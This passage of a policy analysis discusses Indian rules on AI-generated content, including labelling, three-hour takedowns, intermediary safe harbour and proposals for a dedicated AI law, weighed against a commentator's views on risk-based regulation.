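Labelling is an ex ante rule, but Bal's objections to such rules apply less strongly to it, because a label does not stop anyone from using the material. Labels will do less against the agencies she described in 2024, whose customers want viewers to believe that a video is real. The three-hour limit is much further from her approach. It leaves a platform almost no time to consider context, and an official can order a removal without a court reviewing the content first. That speed greatly helps a woman whose image is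 circulating, but it also makes the wrongful removal of a disputed remark about a politician more likely.

The amendments also extend the framework for intermediaries to activities that use AI. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh think this raises new questions about how far safe harbour reaches. The ministry can add duties through rules, but the definition of an intermediary is set by an Act of Parliament, so Bal's question about Grok's status remains open.

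A new Act could settle who answers for what an AI system produces. Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* that in July 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said existing laws had coped with the first problems of AI but India might need dedicated legislation. On 23 October Vaishnaw, the minister, said the risks now warranted a law. He promised a public consultation in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*.

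Bal's 2025 articles do not rule out such a law. She asked for a "forward-looking legal architecture" with rules proportionate to risk, and objected to treating all AI systems alike. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, meets part of that request by proposing a statute that borrows the risk-based design of the EU's AI Act. The statute would impose duties in advance, whereas Bal would often wait for a court. Pattanaik also wants the law to hold the state to the same standard as business. Bal's four considerations cover government censorship of AI output, but not the government's own use of AI systems that may harm people.
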